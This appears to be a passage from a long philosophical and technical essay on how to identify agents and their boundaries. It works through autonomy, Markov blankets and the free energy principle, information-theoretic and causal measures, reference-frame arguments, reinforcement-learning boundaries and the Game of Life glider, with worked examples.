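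A definition that allows habits may still exclude software. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who co-wrote the 2009 definition, later wrote *The Enactive Approach* with Thompson, where they doubt that ordinary computation can reproduce autonomy in full. A programmer can write a variable that decays unless the program replenishes it. But they argue that precariousness is the lack of anything that would keep a component going without the network, not a function that the component performs. The decay variable doesn't meet this condition because the computer keeps it going. They suggest that a full model of autonomy may have to be a material system whose own processes are precarious and closed, and remark that a computer does not typically work like this. If so, a simulated cell would not be autonomous. They don't restrict autonomy to natural tissue, however, since they accept that a closed network in a human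 body can incorporate an artificial part such as a neural prosthesis.

### Modulation and ordinary coupling

The asymmetry condition is harder to defend than the others. Cummins objects that it is circular, because "modulate" is a verb of action and so seems to presuppose an agent. The equations partly resolve this objection. In the equation for $p$, a condition of the interaction changes with the state of the system, and one can check this without deciding whether anything is acting.

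The equations have a different problem. In the sugar example, the cell changed $k$ by closing some of its channels. A modeller could instead write $k$ as a function of the cell's state, $h(S)$, and put it directly into the other equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = h(S)\,(E-S), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = -h(S)\,(E-S).$$

The channels close at the same moments and the same amount of sugar gets through, but the model no longer contains a parameter for the cell to modulate. It consists of two variables that affect each other, which is ordinary coupling. The asymmetry came from how the modeller divided the interaction into variables and parameters.

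Barandiaran and colleagues anticipate part of this, arguing that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the edge of the cliff, cannot easily be rewritten as variables in a way that restores the symmetry. But they admit in their conclusions that whether something counts as modulation or coupling is often "a matter of choice for the modeler", and they call for a more principled account. The causal test had a similar problem in deciding which variables were mechanisms.

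They mention one possible solution, comparing the complexity of the mechanisms that generate the behaviour with that of the interaction. They think progress is more likely to come from connecting asymmetry with normativity. In the sugar example, a modeller would ask whether the channels close when closing them helps the cell survive, and can ask this whichever set of equations the model uses. But to answer it, the modeller must already know which processes make up the cell. Ideally, they write, a researcher could apply the definition almost automatically to a model with unlabelled variables and find the system, its environment and its norms. They acknowledge that their definition can't yet do this.

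## Boundaries found in statistical and causal structure

A researcher might record thousands of unlabelled quantities, some from inside a cell and the rest from the water around it, and try to find the cell only from how the quantities depend on one another. Neuroscientists, physicists and biologists have proposed several ways to do this. Their definitions of a boundary don't refer to goals, so a researcher can look for a system's boundary without knowing what the system is for. As with the soap bubble, what lies inside the boundary may not be an agent.

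### Markov blankets

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988, in work on reasoning under uncertainty. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, illustrate the idea behind them with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause movement in a house. Movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. Someone who already knows that something moved learns nothing more about the alarm from hearing that the cat caused the movement.

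Write $\mu$ for the variables on one side of a boundary, $\eta$ for those on the other and $b$ for the variables in between. Then $b$ is a Markov blanket if

$$p(\mu, \eta \mid b) = p(\mu \mid b)\, p(\eta \mid b).$$

Once $b$ is known, learning $\eta$ doesn't change the probabilities of $\mu$, and learning $\mu$ doesn't change those of $\eta$.

In a causal diagram without loops, a variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Suppose a burglar or a cat can cause movement, and either movement or a power surge can set off an alarm. The blanket of "movement" is then the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge belongs because, once the alarm has gone off, finding out that there was no surge makes movement more likely. These four variables are what a person would need to know to estimate whether something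 moved, but they don't form a physical boundary around the movement.

A chain of five variables shows how little a blanket requires:

$$X_1 \rightarrow X_2 \rightarrow X_3 \rightarrow X_4 \rightarrow X_5.$$

Let $X_1$ be a fair coin that shows 0 or 1, and let each later variable copy the one before it with probability 0.9. If $X_1$ is 1, then $X_5$ is 1 with probability 0.70. But if $X_3$ is 1, then $X_5$ is 1 with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, whatever $X_1$ was. $X_3$ is a blanket between the two ends of the chain, and so is every other interior variable.

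| Blanket | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| $X_2$ | $X_1$ | $X_3, X_4, X_5$ |
| $X_3$ | $X_1, X_2$ | $X_4, X_5$ |
| $X_4$ | $X_1, X_2, X_3$ | $X_5$ |
| $X_2$ and $X_4$ | $X_3$ | $X_1, X_5$ |

All four rows satisfy the formula exactly, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. The formula also treats the two sides of a blanket alike, so an observer who has chosen a blanket still can't use it to determine which side is the system and which is the environment. A rumour passed along a line of five people has the same structure, but that doesn't suggest there is an extra agent between the second person and the fourth.

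### Systems that appear to infer their surroundings

The neuroscientist Karl Friston built a much more ambitious theory on blankets, the free energy principle. It divides the blanket into sensory states, which the inside doesn't directly influence, and active states, which the outside doesn't directly influence. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) illustrates this with a bacillus. Its surface supplies the sensory states, the protein filaments just beneath supply the active states, and the rest of the cell's contents are internal. The paper stipulates that a "thing" is whatever has a Markov blanket.

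Their argument has two steps. The first concerns a system that random disturbances keep pushing around but that has settled into a steady pattern, in which some states are common and others rare. The surprisal of a state $x$ is $\Im(x) = -\ln p(x)$, which is 2.3 for a state with a probability of 10 per cent and 6.9 for one with a probability of 0.1 per cent. The system's average tendency to move is then

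$$f(x) = (Q - \Gamma)\,\nabla \Im(x),$$

where $\nabla\Im$ points in the direction in which surprisal rises fastest. The term with $\Gamma$ moves the system towards more common states and so offsets the disturbances. The term with $Q$ moves it around among equally probable states, and Friston and colleagues call this solenoidal flow. If the system has a suitable blanket, the motion of its internal and active states depends only on the internal and blanket states.

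The second step treats this motion as something like inference. Suppose the wall of a house is a blanket between the room and the outdoor air. When the wall is at 10 degrees, the room averages 16 and the outdoor air averages 4. When the wall is at 14, the room averages 18 and the outdoor air 10. An observer can pair these numbers and treat a room average of 16 as the "belief" that it is about 4 degrees outside. As the wall warms, the average room temperature changes as if the room were revising its estimate.

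Free energy measures how well such beliefs fit. If $\pi$ stands for the internal and blanket states together and $q(\eta)$ for the belief that the observer attributes to the inside, then

$$F = \Im(\pi) + D\big[q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid b)\big].$$

$D$ measures how far the attributed belief differs from the correct probabilities for the outside given the blanket. It is never negative and is zero only if the two agree. As long as $D$ stays constant, any motion that reduces surprisal also reduces $F$. Statisticians also minimise $F$ when they approximate Bayes' rule. Friston and colleagues conclude that anything with a blanket and a steady state of this kind can be read as inferring its surroundings and gathering evidence for its own existence.

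The conclusion applies to far more than agents, since Friston and colleagues attribute a cycle of perception and action to "anything that exists" and has a blanket. In this description, a system's goals are the states it usually occupies, so a thing that tends to stay in place has the goal of staying in place. Attributing that goal to it improves an observer's predictions no more than it did for the rock in the pipe.

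### Objections and replies

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found two definitions of a blanket in the theory's literature and proved that neither implies the other. The first requires that the inside and the outside influence each other only through the blanket. The second is the conditional independence formula, under which the inside and the outside are independent once the blanket is known. One of their counterexamples has one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable, and the external and internal variables never affect each other directly. But their figures imply that the external and internal variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 once the sensory and active variables are known, where the formula requires zero.

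In the house example, a wall at 10 degrees may be warming up or cooling down. If the room is unusually cold for a wall at that temperature, the wall was probably colder an hour ago, which suggests that the air outside was colder too and may still be. An observer who already knows the wall's present temperature can therefore learn more about the weather from the room's temperature.

Friston and colleagues accepted that the definitions differ, but replied that the principle applies only where both hold, which early papers had not made explicit. They also described a form of motion that satisfies both definitions. In its simplest version, the four groups of states influence one another in a chain, from external to sensory to active to internal and back. Biehl and colleagues question whether the names still fit, because the sensory states no longer affect the internal states directly. Friston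 and colleagues think such chains may be widespread where influences have a short range, as in their bacillus.

A second dispute concerns the beliefs. In his original 2013 paper, Friston attributed a belief to the internal states themselves and claimed that the system's motion would make that belief match the correct probabilities. Biehl and colleagues gave a counterexample in which no suitable belief exists, and showed that where one does exist, it can be arbitrarily far from correct. Friston and colleagues answered that a large error does no harm if it is the same everywhere, since the motion depends on how free energy changes and not on its level, but they conceded that nothing guarantees this. They also said that the beliefs belong to the average internal state for a given blanket state, so it is only on average that the system looks as if it is making inferences.

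In a 2021 revision, Biehl and colleagues called this a different proposal, to which their counterexamples don't apply, but raised another doubt about it. Newer versions of the theory attach the belief to the most likely internal state given the blanket, which can be calculated from the blanket alone. In the house, the 16 degrees can be calculated from the wall's 10 degrees without measuring the room, so it is unclear why the belief should belong to the room rather than the wall. This doubt seems to deserve more attention than the dispute about definitions, because it concerns whether the inside does any of the inferring.

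To find out how common blankets are, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined the simplest systems that could meet the theory's requirements, in which the parts affect one another weakly and in proportion to their states. The requirements held only for a very narrow range of parameters, and they included a symmetry between perception and action that would be highly unusual in a living thing. They add that an individual's path is hard to predict from an average. A population may on average maximise the number of genes it passes on, but this hardly predicts what one animal will do next, which depends on that animal's history.

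Defenders responded in different ways. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, argued that the critics had misinterpreted surprisal and free energy, though they credited the critique with improving understanding of the theory. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, derived exact conditions that determine whether limited coupling produces a blanket when the steady state follows a bell-shaped distribution, but left it to later work to check whether realistic systems meet those conditions. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) went further, arguing that essentially all systems have blankets as the number of dimensions grows, provided that "soft" blankets with some leakage count.

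Markov blankets may be too rare or too common to help identify agents. If they are as rare as Aguilera and colleagues found, many living things may not have one. If nearly everything has one, finding a blanket around a bacterium doesn't distinguish it from the water next to it.

Bruineberg and colleagues raise a more philosophical objection. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which help a person reason about a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real edges between an agent and its environment. A scientist may use a blanket to draw conclusions about a cell, but it doesn't follow that the cell uses it to draw conclusions about the water. That claim needs philosophical premises that the mathematics doesn't supply. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, challenged these distinctions, partly by appealing to the view that scientific models are instruments. Another commentary,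 *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022), criticizes the theory more harshly than Bruineberg and colleagues do. It argues that even someone who accepts Friston blankets can't get from them what the theory promises. The five-variable chain supports Bruineberg and colleagues at least in part, because the formula doesn't determine which of the chain's blankets, if any, is a real edge.

### Information carried from past to future

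In 2020 the evolutionary theorist David Krakauer and colleagues suggested looking for individuals through time. In their view, an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its own past into its future, whether or not it has a membrane. They measure this with mutual information, written $I$, which is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let $S$ and $E$ be the states of the candidate system and its environment now, and $S'$ the system's next state. They distinguish three quantities:

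- $I(S; S')$, what the system's present reveals about its future, which they associate with organisms;
- $I(S; S' \mid E)$, what it reveals to someone who already knows the environment, which they associate with colonies;
- $I(E; S' \mid S)$, what the environment adds for someone who already knows the system, which is high in systems that their surroundings drive.

Four systems with two possible states each show how these come apart.

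| System | $I(S;S')$ | $I(S;S' \mid E)$ | $I(E;S' \mid S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stone that is either scratched or not, and stays as it is | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The shadow of an object that never moves | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A weathervane that follows each random gust | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A lamp that someone switches over whenever a coin lands heads | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The stone and the shadow are equally predictable from their own pasts, but the second column shows that the environment already determines what the shadow does. The lamp looks random until the observer takes the coin into account.

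The stone gets a perfect score on the first two measures without doing anything, so persistence in this sense isn't agency. The first measure, $I(S;S')$, is also a problem as a boundary criterion because adding parts to a collection can never lower it. Two scratched stones a mile apart score 2 bits together, while each scores 1 alone. An observer looking for the highest total would include everything, so they need another rule for when to stop.

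### Borders where integration is greatest

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness, has such a rule. It asks how much a collection does as a whole that its parts would not do separately. The calculation begins with a network of elements and the rule by which each one responds to the others. For any set of elements, the researcher works out its cause-effect structure, which is roughly what the set's present state determines about its own previous and next states. The researcher then cuts the influence of one part of the set on the rest and measures how much the structure changes. The integrated information of the set is the change made by the least damaging cut:

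$$\Phi(S) = \min_{\text{cuts}} \; D\big(\text{structure of } S,\ \text{structure of } S \text{ after the cut}\big).$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two structures. A border lies around a set if no overlapping set has a higher $\Phi$.

Suppose elements A and B copy each other at every step, while C copies B and affects nothing. Cutting either link between A and B changes what the pair determines about itself, so the pair has a positive $\Phi$. The set of all three has a $\Phi$ of zero, because C has no influence on A or B that a cut could remove. The boundary therefore encloses only A and B. An element that fed the pair but received nothing back would also stay outside, much as sunlight stays outside a plant on the test for organisational closure. The two distant stones no longer form a unit, because cutting them apart changes nothing.

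In 2017 William Marshall and colleagues used this approach to look for causal borders in a network model of the fission yeast cell cycle. The search requires so much computation that it is limited to small networks. A network of 8 elements has 255 possible sets, one of 20 has more than a million, and all but the smallest sets can be cut in many ways. Biehl also points out that the theory singles out one main unit, and that its developers meant it for networks such as brains, which are already inside an agent, and not for finding agents in a larger world.

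Biehl's own measure has a similar form and is used to find patterns whose parts make one another more probable. For each way of dividing a pattern into parts, it compares the probability of the whole pattern with the probability it would have if the parts occurred independently. The lowest score across all divisions is the one used. If a two-part pattern has probability 0.4 and each part has probability 0.5, the score is $\log_2(0.4/0.25)$, or about 0.68 bits. The parts may lie at different times, which matters when things collide, because a method that finds boundaries separately at each moment can identify two gliders in the Game of Life before they meet and one afterwards, but can't determine whether the survivor is either of the original two. Biehl finds the same problem in Friston's blankets.

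Once the elements of the network are given, we can use integration to find a border without specifying where it should be. A and B have such a border, but they only swap states forever, and there is no reason to think they are trying to do anything.

### Information that keeps a system going

In 2018, Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert came closer to describing agency by asking how a system benefits from information about its environment. They call any correlation between a system and its environment syntactic information, and the part that the system needs to continue existing semantic information. To identify the semantic part, they compare what actually happens with what would have happened if the correlations had been scrambled at the start.

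Let $p(x_0, y_0)$ be the joint probability of the system's and the environment's initial states. The full scramble replaces it with $p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$. Each side keeps the same range of states with the same probabilities, but they no longer have anything to do with each other. Both versions then run for a time $\tau$ under the same physical laws. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability by how low the entropy $H$ of the system's state is at the end, because a living thing that dies and decays can end up in an enormous number of states. The value of the information is the viability lost by scrambling:

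$$\Delta V = H_{\text{scrambled}}(X_\tau) - H_{\text{actual}}(X_\tau).$$

Suppose food is equally likely to lie to the left or the right of a bacterium, whose internal state always matches the correct side, so it swims there and survives. For simplicity, let survival be a single state and death any of 1,024 equally likely ones. The entropy at the end is then 0 bits. If the correlation between the bacterium's state and the food's location is scrambled, the bacterium swims the wrong way half the time, and the final entropy is 6 bits. One bit of information about the food therefore adds 6 bits of viability. If the bacterium's state also reflected whether the sun was up, and this made no difference to its survival, scrambling that correlation alone would not change its viability. The bacterium would have 2 bits of syntactic information but only 1 bit of semantic information.

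The measure correctly assigns no semantic information to a stone on a hillside, which lasts just as long after its correlations with the weather have been scrambled. It also introduces a standard that the system can fail to meet. The calculation doesn't need a designer or an observer's guess about goals, but it does need a given division between system and environment. An observer could also use the measure to help find boundaries, by trying many divisions and looking for those with the most semantic information.

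However, something can depend on information without acting on it. Suppose many gardens each have a sugar cube under a small shelter, and the shelter's position varies from garden to garden. The cube's position is correlated with the shelter's, and scrambling this correlation would leave most of the cubes in the rain, where they would dissolve. The cubes therefore have semantic information, even though someone else put them under the shelters. Entropy is also an imperfect proxy for survival, since a bacterium frozen solid may have lower entropy than a living one.

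### Actions that originate inside

The sugar cube plays no part in bringing about its own position. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, tried to measure how far an action comes from inside a system. They simulated creatures called animats, each with a "brain" of up to eight on-off elements: two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them. An animat moves left or right along the bottom of a grid 35 units wide and 16 high, while blocks fall diagonally one at a time. It has to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. A sensor switches on when a block is directly above it, so the animat needs some memory even to tell which way a block is moving.

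Juel and colleagues evolved 50 populations of 100 animats in each of three conditions for 30,000 generations. The more often an animat caught and avoided the right blocks, the more offspring it left.

| Condition | Sensors | Catch sizes | Avoid sizes | Runs with at least 80 per cent success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 3 | 49 of 50 |
| One sensor | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 of 50 |
| Hard task | 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 48 of 50 |

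To find what caused a motor's state, Juel and colleagues looked at every combination of sensors and hidden elements one step earlier. The strength of a candidate cause, $\alpha$, measures on a logarithmic scale how much more probable the candidate is given the motor's state than it would be after the least damaging cut between the two. The strongest candidate is the actual cause. When one animat moved right, one motor was off because a sensor and a hidden element had both been on, with a strength of 1.415 bits (a ratio of about 2.7). The other motor was on because of a sensor and two hidden elements, with a strength of 0.415 bits, and the two motors' joint state had that same cause with another 0.415 bits. Juel and colleagues divide each strength equally among the elements in the cause, so hidden elements account for about 1.26 of the 2.25 bits behind this move.

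They then traced the causes of the causes back for up to 15 steps, or until only sensors were left. For the main comparisons in the one-sensor condition, they used the animats with more than 80 per cent success. Hidden elements made up a larger share of the causes of these animats' actions than of the baseline animats' actions, both one step back and along the whole chain. The animats with the hard task had longer and more complex chains than the baseline animats, but the share of hidden elements was no larger because these animats also relied more on their sensors. Having to remember more made the causes of an action reach further back inside the animat, while having to distinguish more kinds of block spread the immediate causes over more elements.

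The connections to the motors hardly differed between conditions, so a wiring diagram alone would have missed some of this. The measure also applies to single actions, and the same animat can make the same move for different reasons at different times. But it counts everything that comes through a sensor as external, even when the sensor is on only because the animat has just moved under the block. More importantly, a wound-up clock would get the highest possible hidden share because it has no sensors, even though its movement, like a tremor, comes from inside without serving any norm.

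Juel and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed in advance which elements made up each animat. They suggest a stricter definition, under which an agent must have stable borders that it defines and maintains itself, and must perform actions that originate within them. This would exclude the clock, which doesn't maintain its borders. They propose using integrated information to find the borders and their own causal analysis to find where actions originate, but the experiment didn't test this combination.

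### Three classes of information processing

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* sets a minimum condition that a system must meet to be considered a possible agent. It sorts systems by how their output $R$ depends on their input $I$, apart from random noise $\varepsilon$.

- **Class I** systems have no memory. They scale the input by a factor that doesn't depend on it: $R(t) = \alpha(t)\,I(t) + \varepsilon(t)$.
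- **Class II** systems may have memory, but they transform the input by a fixed rule $\mathcal{T}$: $R(t) = \mathcal{T}[I(t)] + \varepsilon(t)$.
- **Class III** systems change the rule as a result of their own output: $R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t$, where $\mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t)$.

Under this proposal, an agent must be a Class III system, but not every Class III system is an agent. The paper compares simulations of a simplified thermostat, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it) and an adaptive memristor, which also adjusts its sensitivity according to slow averages of its own activity. When the input rises and falls regularly, a graph of output against input shows two fixed lines for the thermostat, a repeating loop for the memristor and a gradually drifting loop for the adaptive memristor.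 An experimenter could look for these signatures in a circuit, a culture of neurons or a program without knowing the system's purpose.

The paper's classes are less clear than its graphs. The simulated thermostat switches on and off on a timetable regardless of its input, so it doesn't regulate anything. The paper puts on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also only switch on and off, in Class II. It puts recurrent neural networks in Class III, but a trained one whose connections no longer change has a memory and a fixed rule, which is the definition of Class II.

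The line between the upper two classes also depends on how the modeller writes the equations. The adaptive device changes its sensitivity and its offset. If the modeller counts these two quantities as part of the device's internal state, alongside its resistance, the device follows a single fixed rule with a larger memory and moves down to Class II. The sugar channels in the cell membrane raised the same problem for the distinction between modulation and coupling. Adaptation also does not show that the device has a norm of its own, because the modellers chose the target levels of activity towards which it adjusts.

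### Boundaries without agents

Each of these measures picks out something real about a system, but a system can satisfy any one of them without being an agent.

| Measure | Does it need a boundary to start with? | Something that satisfies it without being an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Markov blanket | No | The middle of a chain of five variables |
| Information from past to future | It compares candidate boundaries | A scratched stone |
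| Greatest integration | No | Two elements that copy each other |
| Semantic information | Yes | A sugar cube under a shelter |
| Causes inside the system | Yes | A wound-up clock |
| Class III processing | Yes | An adaptive memristor |

The first three measures identify boundaries but not agency, unless one accepts Friston's view that everything with a Markov blanket infers and acts. Causal analysis and the information-processing classes describe abilities that an agent probably needs, but neither includes a standard by which an action could count as a failure. Semantic information does include one, the system's continued existence, which theorists of biological autonomy also use as a basis for norms. If it were combined with a test of whether the system's own actions maintain the correlations it depends on, it would exclude the sugar cube and include the bacterium. A researcher would still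 have to choose the variables, the length of time $\tau$ and the measure of viability before calculating anything.

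## Whether a boundary can be fixed without an observer's choice

Each of these methods requires a person to make choices first, such as which variables, time scale or list of processes to use. Barandiaran and colleagues think that a genuine agent draws its own boundary, which an observer can discover. Abel and colleagues think that nobody can determine whether a system is an agent without making such choices, and they call the choices arbitrary.

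### The regress argument

In 1968 Hans Jonas asked what gives an artefact its identity. He answered that people do, by remembering it and passing on the memory. The artefact's identity therefore depends on the identity of the people who remember it, and if theirs also came from someone else, the explanation would never get started. Jonas concluded that a living thing's identity is "owned by, not loaned to" it. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the same reasoning to boundaries:

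1. If a system has a boundary only because an observer draws it, there must be an observer.
2. An observer is an agent, so the observer has a boundary too.
3. If another observer has to draw that boundary, a third must draw the second observer's, and so on without end.
4. So at least one agent has a boundary that no other agent drew.

Even if this argument works, it doesn't show that a bacterium has a boundary of its own, because the agent in step 4 could be a human being. It also provides no way to find such a boundary.

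Step 2 is also open to doubt. An observer needs a working brain to draw a boundary, but the observer need not have an exact boundary. Step 3 overlooks the possibility that two people draw each other's boundaries. That would be circular, but circularity alone is hardly grounds for rejecting it in a theory built on processes that enable one another.

The argument also doesn't rule out the more moderate view that a boundary is relative to a description. A train may move at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and at zero relative to its seated passengers, and both figures are correct whether or not anyone measures them. If boundaries are relative in this way, no regress begins, because a description isn't an agent and doesn't need a boundary of its own.

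The regress is therefore a reason to want self-drawn boundaries, but it isn't evidence that they exist. That evidence has to come from organisational closure, which Barandiaran and colleagues call an "objective criterion" for picking out a system from a set of processes. Even this criterion may not give a person a single boundary, because Barandiaran and colleagues allow several autonomous organisations to overlap in the same material. A person's metabolism, immune system and social habits could each have a different boundary, so anyone who asks where the person ends has to specify which organisation they mean.

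Barandiaran and colleagues also leave open whether features of the environment that continually depend on an agent should count as part of it. Suppose a beaver's dam would wash away without the beaver's repairs, and the beaver couldn't survive without the pond behind the dam. The closure test would then put the dam inside the beaver's boundary, which few biologists would expect.

### Four conditions and four prior choices

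Abel and colleagues divide Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of an agent into four conditions. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to its inputs. They argue that an observer must make a choice before checking any of these conditions.

The observer has to choose causal variables to find the source of an action. A wall hit by a wrecking ball could count as acting when it falls over, although it seems better to attribute the action to the ball and its operator. The observer also needs a principle that rules out empty goals, such as a rock's goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, because a zero reward is consistent with any behaviour. Finally, the observer has to decide which changes count as adaptation. A fixed policy adapts if changing its output in response to a new input is enough, but not if the policy itself has to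 change.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may function as part of what the person acts and observes with. Anna Harutyunyan, a coauthor, had noted in 2020 that one could plausibly draw the boundary to include or exclude the stick.

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, but their supporting claims don't fully establish this because they allow for exceptions. They claim that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, that the choice of variables decides the verdict in some cases, and that many systems are adaptive in one frame but not in another. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and acknowledge that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof. Without a definition,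 it is hard to establish whether two frames describe the same system or how to translate a verdict from one to the other.

A choice among several plausible options need not be arbitrary, since there may be good reasons to prefer one. Abel and colleagues seem to accept this when they call for research into principles for selecting frames, such as how well a frame helps an observer predict or explain a system.

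They also acknowledge that the boundary may seem different from the other conditions, because choosing a boundary amounts to choosing which system to ask about. If one observer asks about a person and another asks about a person with a stick, they may get different answers without disagreeing, just as London and England have different populations. To show that the boundary matters in a deeper way, someone would have to show that moving it changes something important even when the whole arrangement stays the same.

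### What changes when the line moves

Jiang (2019) studied such cases in reinforcement learning in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*. A program that plays a video game often shrinks the screen image before its neural network processes it. A theorist can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, so that the agent receives the small image, or as part of the agent, so that it receives the large one. The program does the same thing either way, but the usual theory defines several quantities in terms of what the agent receives.

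One of these is the Bellman error, which measures whether a program's predictions of future reward are consistent with one another. If $f(s,a)$ is the prediction for taking action $a$ in state $s$, the error is

$$f(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} f(s',a') \,\big|\, s,a\big],$$

where $r$ is the next reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Jiang's smallest example has only one step and one action, so the error is simply the prediction minus the average reward. Two situations, A and B, are equally likely. The reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, but the program can't distinguish them and always predicts 0.5.

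| Where A and B become indistinguishable | What the agent receives | Average reward | Prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | A or B | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| In the environment | The same state every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The predictions are therefore perfect or rather poor depending on where the theorist draws the line.

The best policy can also change. In a simplified version of another of Jiang's examples, a robot goes through one of two doors and finds a lamp that is either red or green. The lamp is red with probability 0.9 behind the left door and 0.6 behind the right. The robot earns 1 for pressing the button that matches the lamp's colour. Its camera records colour, but its software converts the picture to greyscale before the robot chooses a button.

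If the conversion is part of the agent, the agent receives colour pictures. The best policy is then to press the matching button, which always succeeds, whichever door the agent takes. If the conversion is part of the environment, the agent receives grey pictures. The best policy is then to take the left-hand door and press red, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A grey-seeing robot that learned by copying a colour-seeing expert might pick up a habit of taking the right-hand door, which is harmless for the expert but would limit the robot to succeeding at most 60 per cent of the time. Jiang shows that an expert's demonstrations can be completely useless to a learner that receives less information.

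Other quantities are the same wherever the boundary is drawn. A robot that always takes the left door and presses red succeeds 90 per cent of the time under any boundary, and an experimenter can confirm this by running it many times. Jiang's main result is a new analysis of a standard learning algorithm, whose assumptions and guarantees hold for every boundary. The analysis refers to states only through the predictions the program can make. In the example with A and B, the program always earns 0.5 on average. The older analysis guaranteed 0.5 under one boundary but only −0.5 under the other, whereas Jiang's guarantees 0.5 under both. Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's paper to show that some quantities depend on the boundary, but it is equally good evidence that theorists can sometimes remove this dependence.

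Recorded data may not show which description is right. Suppose a program encounters a huge number of situations, none of them twice, and receives a reward of 0 or 1 in each. The rewards may be coin flips, or each situation may have its own fixed reward. Jiang proves that no algorithm can reliably tell these cases apart from such a record. Repeating a situation would help, but an experimenter first has to decide what counts as the same situation. Restoring a simulator's entire memory, including its random number generator, will produce the same outcome every time, while repeating the earlier moves may produce a different one.

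Still, some boundaries are less sensible than others. Jiang describes an extreme case, which moves every future chance event into the environment's starting state. An agent that receives this state has the result of every coin flip in advance, and its best policy uses those results. This policy can be defined, but it would be a strange standard for judging a card player, who can't know which cards are coming.

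The robot's construction also lets an experimenter find exactly where the colour information disappears, by changing the lamp's colour and following the signal. Observers can then agree on how the converter processes the signal and still disagree about which side of the boundary it belongs on.

### The choice of variables in a causal test

The causal test has a similar problem because, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, its results depend on which variables the modeller chooses. In their example of a mouse on ice, leaving out one or more of the three variables (direction, square and cheese) changes which agents the test identifies from the same experiments.

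| Variables in the model | What the test finds |
|---|---|
| Direction, square and cheese | An agent that chooses a direction to get cheese |
| Square and cheese | An agent that chooses a square to get cheese |
| Direction and square | An agent that chooses a direction to reach a square |
| Direction only | No agent |

In the first row, the ice is part of the environment. In the second, the action is ending up in a square, so the ice is part of the agent, which seems to make a mistake one time in four. In the third, the test wrongly identifies a means as the goal, because the mouse still responds to the ice and the model contains nothing beyond the square for the mouse to care about.

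An agent appears in every model that includes both something the mouse controls and a consequence the mouse cares about, even if only as a means to something else. Zachary Kenton has said he expects this to hold more generally, so describing a system in less detail would change the number of agents and their decisions but not whether there are any agents. He had no results to support this. If he is right, the modeller's choices affect where agency is located more than whether it is present.

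The split between mechanism variables and object-level variables is harder to defend. Carey has criticised it, as have MacDermott and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues build the split into their definition of a model, so their algorithm doesn't discover which variables are which. A different split can change whether the test finds an agent, because only a change in a mechanism counts as a change of policy.

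The modeller isn't completely free, though. Kenton and colleagues assume that an experimenter has a definite procedure for measuring and setting every variable, including the mechanisms. The iciness of the floor meets this requirement, but "the mouse's real intention" wouldn't unless someone could explain how to measure and change it. The requirement excludes many possible models, but none of the four in the table.

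### Finding the edge of a glider

A glider in the Game of Life is a useful test because the game's rules are known. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. In the diagram, `#` marks a live cell.

```
step 0      step 1
. # .       . . .
. . #       # . #
# # #       . # #
. . .       . # .
```

Two cells have died, two have come alive and three have survived. According to *Glider*, an entry in an online catalogue of Game of Life patterns, the shape repeats every four steps, each time one square further along a diagonal.

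The glider depends on some cells staying dead as much as on others staying alive. If someone switches on the dead cell in the middle of the first grid, the whole pattern disappears within four steps. The obvious boundary, which includes only the five live cells, therefore leaves out cells the glider depends on.

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist, has used the glider as a simple model of a self-maintaining individual since *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul give the most complete version of the analysis in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*. They define a process as a rule that takes a cell and its eight neighbours and determines whether the middle cell comes alive, dies, stays alive or stays dead. One process depends on another if it needs the state that the other produces.

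Beer and colleagues found 352 processes connected by 5,912 dependencies. The processes cover 16 arrangements, because a glider has two shapes, each of which can face in four directions and has a mirror image. Thirty-two of the processes depend on others, but no other process depends on them. These 32 involve "waste" that the glider sheds as it moves, and they fall outside the closed network for the same reason that a waste gas falls outside a cell. The researchers didn't have to decide separately to leave them out.

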